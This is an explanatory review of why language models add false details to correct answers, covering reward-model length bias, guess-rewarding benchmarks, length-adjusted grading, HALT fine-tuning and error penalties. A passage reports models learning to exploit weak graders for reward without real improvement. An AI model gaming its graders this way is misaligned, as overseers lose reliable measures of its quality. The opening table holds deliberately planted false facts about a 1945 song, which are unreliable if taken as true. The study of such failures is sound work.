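| Vaughn Monroe and his Orchestra (the core answer) | Vaughn Monroe | Yes |
| released it in late 1945 | late 1945 | No: early 1945 |
| as Victor 20-1638 | 20-1638 | No: 20-1637 |
| with a total run of 28 weeks. | 28 weeks | No: 29 weeks |
| It finished 1946 as the no. 5 record of the year. | 1946, no. 5 | Yes, both |
| Redd Evans | Redd Evans | Yes |
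| and Bob Russell wrote it | Bob Russell | No: David Mann |
| in 1942. | 1942 | No: 1941 |
| *Variety* confirmed the ranking in December 1946 | *Variety*, December 1946 | No |
| and credited the song's modulation for its long success. | none | No |

The core answer is correct, so the paragraph would be a partial hallucination. Three of the false figures are off by 1, and nothing in the wording would alert a reader who didn't know the song. Because the errors are planted, the example shows what such small errors look like but not how often models make them.

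Planted errors also had little effect on how predictable the text was to a language model. Measured with Qwen3-8B, the perplexity of the English texts in HaluCheck rose from 11.05 to 12.14 when errors were added, and that of the Chinese texts rose from 16.67 to 16.74. This is weak evidence that the substitutes are plausible to a model, because one very unlikely digit may barely change the perplexity of a whole text.

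### Whether wrong dates are easier to find

Numbers and names might instead seem error-prone because annotators find errors in them more easily. An annotator can look up a song's release date, but to check whether a key change made the song successful, they have to decide what would count as evidence that it did.

Disagreements among Zhao's annotators fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims on which their three annotators differed. For 35 percent, the judgement depended on how strict the annotator was, as with the claim that Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. Another 26 percent were subjective and ambiguous, such as a claim that an actor had "showcased his appeal in the fashion industry". If annotators tend to accept vague claims when in doubt, the measured error rate for those claims will be too low, and exact details will look worse by comparison.

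Some errors also can't be traced to a single wrong word. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes relational errors, which are errors in how a statement relates its parts. For example, an answer might name two real people correctly but wrongly call one the other's teacher. A study that counts only wrong entities could miss this error or attribute it to one of the names.

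The results from Martin-Boyle and colleagues point the other way, because their scientists tended to miss citation errors, and citations consist largely of names and numbers. One expert also accepted as accurate an answer about testing a microphone array, including its figure of 8 faulty microphones out of 185. The expert objected that the answer left out the main test, and recorded a chronological error that the system's developer had missed.

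The errors that are easiest to find therefore probably depend on how people check. Someone who looks up every detail will catch a wrong year quickly. An expert who relies on memory may notice that events are missing or out of order but accept a false page number. HalluScore's verified answers are so short that its annotators would usually have needed another source to check an added detail.

### The measurement that would settle the question

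Researchers need an error rate for each type of added detail, which means counting the correct details as well as the wrong ones. They would first set aside the core answer and split the rest into claims small enough to check an event separately from its date. They would then assign each claim a type, such as year, quantity, person, place or cause, before anyone checks whether it is true. Otherwise, knowing that a claim is wrong could influence how they classify it.

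Researchers would also need to know how many errors of each type the annotators miss. Suppose that dates and causal claims are both wrong 10 percent of the time, but annotators catch 95 percent of the wrong dates and only half of the wrong causal claims. The measured error rates would be 9.5 and 5 percent, making dates look almost twice as error-prone. Planting known errors of each type, as Qiu and colleagues did to test detectors, would show how much to correct the rates.

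The study would need only about 430 independent claims of each type, or more if errors cluster within answers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 percent. HalluScore's roughly 240 partial hallucinations would be a good place to start, because annotators have already recorded the false words. Researchers could sort those words by type, then count all the names, numbers and other details that the same models added to their correct answers.

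## Why models elaborate, and what reduces unsupported detail

A model that has given the right name could stop there and avoid adding anything false. It often continues because the people and programs that judge its answers, in training and testing, tend to score fuller ones higher.

### Training on human preferences

Developers usually refine chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people choose the longer answer more often, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself.

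*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and Goyal, 2023) tested how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from length. In three settings, longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned a bias towards length from the preference data.

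A false date lengthens an answer as much as a true one, so a reward for length favors both equally. The experiment explains why trained models write more, but it does not measure how often the extra text is wrong.

Removing length from the reward altogether could overcorrect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. The longer answer may give evidence that a vague one lacks, and some users explicitly ask for detail.

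### What readers prefer and what they believe

Readers who can't check a detail may take its exactness as a sign of knowledge. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025), who works at the AI testing company Giskard, describes a model that gave confident details of a non-existent agreement between France and Italy. Dora also found that the models users liked best on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, were not always the most resistant to hallucination.

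Later results from Giskard are less clear. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that a model's LMArena rating strongly predicts its overall resistance to hallucination but barely predicts its resistance to misinformation. Berenstein suggests that users prefer models that don't contradict them. But elsewhere in the post, Berenstein reports that more capable models do resist misinformation better.

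People can also prefer an answer without believing it. To test whether length itself makes people trust an answer, researchers would have to show them short and long versions that are equally accurate, then ask how likely each is to be right. Researchers can't use votes on a public site to separate the effect of length from the effects of content or tone.

### Graders that award points for coverage

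HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, scores each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that conversation. A longer response has more chances to meet the criteria, even if much of it is of little use to the person asking. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company acknowledges this and adjusts the scores for length. If $S$ is the score out of 100 and $L$ is the response length in characters, the adjusted score is

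$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - 2.99 \times \frac{L-2000}{500}$$

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character response unchanged, subtracts 2.99 points at 2,500 characters, and adds 2.99 at 1,500. OpenAI estimated the adjustment rate by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness, and calculated separate rates for other versions of the test. The table gives raw scores, adjusted scores and average lengths for two models.

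| Test | Points per 500 characters | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.9, adjusted to 51.4 (1,922 characters) | 52.1, adjusted to 55.0 (1,514) |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 21.3, adjusted to 22.9 (1,794) | 27.1, adjusted to 31.4 (1,450) |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 40.7, adjusted to 38.4 (2,775) | 56.6, adjusted to 54.0 (2,894) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.6, adjusted to 94.7 (1,919) | 95.3, adjusted to 95.5 (1,511) |

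On the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 1.2 points before adjustment and 3.6 after, so two thirds of the adjusted lead comes from writing less. On the professional version, the lead is nearly the same before and after adjustment.

The adjustment can also reorder models. A team at the Korean company NAVER trained a medical model, KMed-31B, partly on rubric scores. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), KMed-31B had the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard of the models compared, at 41.87. After adjustment it fell to 25.25, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.21 and Claude Opus 5 at 31.97. The figure for Sol differs from OpenAI's, presumably because the version or settings were different. If the team used OpenAI's adjustment rate, the 16.6-point drop implies that KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters.

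The adjustment directly counters the pressure from rubrics by removing the average advantage of writing more. But it penalizes all text at the same rate, so an 80-character sentence lowers the score on the main test by about half a point whether it contains a useful warning or an invented dose. The rate is also based on OpenAI's own models, and another company's models might gain more or less from each extra paragraph.

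The credit for short answers is harder to justify when they are extremely short. If the formula applied even at zero length, an empty response would get about 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is only 20.2. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar adjustment but keeps any response with a safety-critical error at zero, so brevity can't offset a dangerous mistake. A harmless response that says very little would still get credit.

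### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when uncertain will score higher than one that declines to answer.

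The company illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. OpenAI proposes that the main benchmarks should penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. It argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't be enough while hundreds of other tests still reward guessing.

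This argument is about whole answers, but it also applies to added details. If a rubric gives a point for the correct year of an event and has no penalty for a wrong one, the model can only gain by guessing the year. If the grader ignores everything beyond the core answer, as in SimpleQA Verified, a false addition doesn't lower the score. Neither scoring method gives developers a reason to train the model to leave out details it doesn't know.

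### Writing more when uncertain

Even when told to be concise, models sometimes write responses that could be shorter without losing information. Zhang and colleagues call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They found that models' verbose answers were also more uncertain. They identify five forms of verbosity compensation. The table shows four, and the fifth is unnecessary formatting.

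| Form | Reference answer | Model's response | Effect on the number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 3029 (the size of a dataset) | "It is very large" | Replaces an exact claim with a vague one |
| Repeating the question | Dracula (the plant genus with more species) | "Pistacia has more species" | Adds none |
| Listing | Bunny costumes | "Pig, donkey, rabbit" | Adds candidate answers |
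| Extra detail | Jakeem Grant (the fastest 40-yard dash) | "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" | Adds a new claim |

Extra detail is the form of verbosity most likely to turn a correct answer into a partial hallucination. Its frequency varies by model and question type. It was the most common form for Llama-3-70B on questions about research papers, at 32.87 percent of the responses examined. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question instead. The annotators looked only at verbose responses that were not fully correct, so these shares don't show how often an otherwise correct answer included a false detail.

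Zhang and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on the probabilities of the first token. When the model is confident, the token that begins the answer is much more probable than the others. When it isn't, the probabilities are more even, and the model may start with a safe word, such as one from the question. Such a word usually can't end a sentence, so the model has to keep writing. They examined this in individual examples but did not test it experimentally.

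Their remedy is to ask a weaker model first and pass the question to a stronger one if the response is longer than three tokens. With Mistral-7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.2 percent of final responses were verbose, compared with 29.4 percent for GPT-4o alone. The procedure keeps the first short response it gets, without making either model more certain.

### Training a model to leave things out

Standard fine-tuning uses complete reference answers, which may include facts that the model never learned. This trains the model to make that kind of statement whether or not it has learned the fact. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that changes the training answers to fit what the model has already learned.

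The researchers have the model draft several answers to each training prompt. They split a draft into fragments, and a larger model, Llama3-405B, checks each one against a reference such as the subject's Wikipedia article. In a biography, where the fragments are mostly independent, the researchers delete the wrong ones. In a mathematical solution, each step depends on earlier ones, so they delete everything from the first error onwards and write "Unsure from here" in its place. They then fine-tune the model on the shortened answers. The trained model answers users without an extra checking step.

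The researchers can adjust how cautious the model becomes. If they build the training answer from one of the less accurate drafts, fewer fragments remain and the model learns to omit more.

When Llama3-70B was trained at the most cautious setting on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming together, an average of 87 percent of the fragments it produced were correct, up from 51 percent with standard fine-tuning. The paper reports completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, less consistently. The abstract gives it as 53 percent of standard fine-tuning's level, the introduction as 51 percent, and the results section as 25 percent on average. These figures are compatible if 25 percent is the actual completeness and the other two are relative to standard fine-tuning.

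On that reading, an answer that needs ten fragments would contain about 4.7 correct and 4.5 wrong ones after standard fine-tuning, and about 2.5 correct and 0.4 wrong ones after HALT. HALT would therefore remove more than nine tenths of the errors, but also nearly half of the correct material.

Choosing what to omit matters more than shortening the answer. One comparison method, RandomTrim, cuts fragments from the end until answers are as short on average as HALT's. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine correctness and completeness, for biographies. FactTune, another training method, had no result for the 70B model.

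| Model | Standard fine-tuning | RandomTrim | FactTune | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.26 | 0.12 | not given | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

RandomTrim scored far below HALT in all four cases, though the two scored about the same on medical questions. HALT scored below standard fine-tuning for Mistral and Gemma, which knew very little about these mostly obscure people. The table measures completeness against everything a full biography needs. When the researchers counted only facts the model could produce before fine-tuning, HALT scored 0.68 for Mistral and 0.57 for Gemma, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 for standard fine-tuning. This supports OpenAI's argument that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge even if it knows little.

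Omission can also lower an answer's score from a judge. When a language model compared HALT's answers with those of the original Llama3-70B, it chose HALT's biographies in 66.0 percent of decided cases, but its medical answers in only 45.4 percent and its programs in 41.8 percent. Training on such judgements would push the model back towards complete but less reliable answers in medicine and programming.

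A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and labels them "Uncertain". Its answers were roughly as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and the unlabelled fragments were about as accurate as HALT's. This suits a programmer who would rather fix a doubtful line than get an incomplete program. The researchers did not try it on biographies, because a model could add any number of "uncertain" statements about a person.

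### Deleting details from one answer

One of HALT's published training examples is a response to a request for information about Daniel the Stylite. At the most cautious setting, the response is a single sentence stating that he died on 11 December 493.

Suppose a user asks who Daniel was, and a model replies that he was a Christian saint, born around 409, who lived on a pillar near Constantinople for 50 years and died on 11 December 493. This reply makes six claims. The duration is wrong, since Daniel spent about 33 years on the pillar, but the core answer is correct, so this is a partial hallucination.

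| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Factual precision | Says who he was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, "for 50 years" | 5 of 6 | 83% | Yes |
| Duration deleted | 5 of 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Duration changed to "for several decades" | 6 of 6 | 100% | Yes |
| Only the date of death | 1 of 1 | 100% | No |

Shortening the answer to only the date of death raises precision from 83 to 100 percent but leaves the user's question unanswered. Deleting only the duration is much better, but it requires the model to identify which detail is wrong. If the model assigns the same confidence to four details, one of them false, it must either keep all four or delete three true details along with the false one.

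HALT's less cautious versions of this response add the stylite's birth around 409 and his sainthood, then his feast day. None mentions the pillar that explains why he is called a stylite. The method keeps fragments because they are correct, whether or not they matter to the question. A developer could reduce this problem by identifying the core answer separately and applying the strictest standard only to added details.

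### Stating a coarser fact

A model that is uncertain of an exact value can give a less precise one that is more likely to be correct, such as "for several decades" instead of "for 50 years". For a date, it might start with the exact year, estimate how likely that is to be right, and widen the answer to a decade or century until the estimate passes a chosen threshold.

The benefit of being less specific grows with the number of details. Suppose an answer dates ten events, and the model has a 70 percent chance of getting each year right and a 95 percent chance of getting each decade right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten dates are right is about 3 percent with years and 60 percent with decades.

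Vague answers lose information. A reader who learns only that two events happened in the 1940s can't tell which came first. A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are correct would tend to become vague, because a date like "within the last thousand years" is almost always true, even though it is almost never useful.

Graders such as SimpleQA's and FreshQA's can deny credit to a true but approximate core answer, so training a model to do well on those tests does little to teach it when a rough figure is the better answer. The model can be approximate more freely in added details, which usually have no reference value.

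### Rewards that penalise false claims

Training can instead set a price on errors. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each supported claim and loses $\lambda$ points for each unsupported one. If a claim has probability $q$ of being supported, adding it changes the expected reward by

$$q - \lambda(1-q)$$

This is positive only if $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should include any claim that is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a penalty of 3 and 90 percent with a penalty of 9. By contrast, until the answer reaches its target length, F1@K can reward claims that are probably wrong.

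In GPT-4o's biographies, text after the first hundred words had a precision of about 89 percent. At a penalty of 3, a typical claim from that part would be worth including. At a penalty of 9, including it would slightly lower the expected score, and the model should keep only the claims it rates as more likely to be true. The right penalty depends on the use. It should be higher for drug doses, where a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one, than for feast days, where an error hardly matters.

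FactTune, a related method, samples several answers from a model, scores them with FActScore, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In the biography comparison, it did better than standard fine-tuning for Mistral, about the same for Llama-3-8B, and worse for Gemma. It has no setting for trading completeness against correctness, so a developer can't choose a stricter version for medicine and a looser one for trivia.

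Penalties for errors work only when the grader detects the errors. KMed-31B's rubrics included negative weights for errors, yet the model's score fell by more than 16 points when its team adjusted for length. Another language model, Kimi-K3, wrote those rubrics in advance from the conversation alone, so it had to predict which errors a reply might make. A false date it didn't predict could go unpenalized. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* also cites research in which models learned to exploit weak graders, gaining reward without improving according to better judges.

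Training on rubrics can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. The same report describes an earlier medical model, ConRub-Med, whose score on HealthBench Hard rose from 9.46 to 33.17 while its score on difficult multiple-choice questions fell from 22.41 to 17.55. NAVER's team trained separate models for conversations and for questions with reference answers, then combined them. The combined model largely kept its multiple-choice scores.

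### Checking and removing claims afterwards

A system can also let the model write freely, check each claim, and delete those that fail. This works with any model, since it needs no retraining, but it can remove only the errors that the checker finds.

Suppose an answer has 50 claims, of which 5 are unsupported. A checker that accepts 36 percent of unsupported claims, as EAVer did, and wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported ones would on average delete 3.2 unsupported claims and 4.5 supported ones. The share of claims that are supported would rise from 90 to 95.7 percent. But if each claim has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsupported, the share of such answers with at least one unsupported claim would fall only from nearly 100 percent to 84 percent.

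Deletion can also damage the text that remains. If a system removes the claim that a judge served on a high court but keeps the next sentence, "He left in 2011", the reader won't know what he left. The system then has to rewrite the passage and check the rewrite. Searching for evidence on every claim adds delay and cost, which may be acceptable for a medical report but not for a quick reply.

In retrieval, the system finds relevant documents before the model writes and puts passages from them into the prompt, so the model can copy details such as dates instead of recalling them. By OpenAI's figures, search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's answers that contained an error.

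Retrieved text doesn't prevent all false details. The models in RAGTruth often added unsupported details even with the source text in the prompt. Retrieval can also give the model more to write about. In the study of legal systems, GPT-5 made nearly twice as many claims per answer with one search method as with the other.

### Why asking for brevity can backfire

Longer answers contain more errors, but Giskard's tests found that telling models to keep answers short can make some errors more common. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 876 prompts based on satirical or misleading material in English, French and Spanish. Of these, 446 included instructions such as "answer the question in a few words", and the other 430 had neutral instructions or none. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each response repeated the falsehood as fact.

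The models resisted misinformation less often when told to be brief. The difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not for the other six, which included Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 84 percent of cases under neutral instructions to 64 percent when told to be brief.

One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had such a plan. A brief reply could be just "Italy", which is false but looks like the answer the user requested. Dora argues that an effective rebuttal has to be longer, because the model must reject the premise and explain why.

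Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the judges accepted any reply saying the model was unaware of such an event, and "I know of no such plan" is only six words. An instruction to answer in a few words may imply that a short answer exists, making the model less likely to question the premise. Le Jeune and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

These results don't contradict the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's shorter biographies were more accurate. A request for a biography has no false premise to correct, so the model can stop after the facts it knows best. Those biographies were also at least 100 words long, which is enough room for a correction, whereas some of Giskard's prompts asked for only a few words. Accuracy could therefore improve as an answer shrinks from 500 words to 100, then fall if a tighter limit leaves no room for a necessary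 correction.

The two studies also count errors differently. In Giskard's example, the long wrong reply named Italy, then added a secret agreement, a code name for it and the two leaders who had supposedly signed it. The one-word reply contains one error and the long reply several, but Le Jeune and colleagues would count each reply as one failure. Their test measures whether the model accepts a false premise, not whether a correct answer comes with false additions, so it isn't evidence that brevity increases partial hallucination. Their published comparison of brief and neutral instructions also leaves out the benchmark's 679 ordinary factual questions.

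Giskard's brevity test included only models that don't reason before answering. A December 2025 update added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Berenstein found that these models were better at rejecting a false claim that the user stated openly, but had no significant advantage when the falsehood was hidden in a leading question. In the earlier test, demanding brevity did harm on leading questions of this kind.

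A developer could limit added details and still leave room for corrections by telling a model to answer the question, point out any false assumption in it, and then stop. To test this, researchers could give the same models true-premise and false-premise questions under three instructions: this one, a plain request for brevity, and a neutral prompt. They would need to count accepted false premises and false added details separately, because an instruction that reduces one could increase the other.
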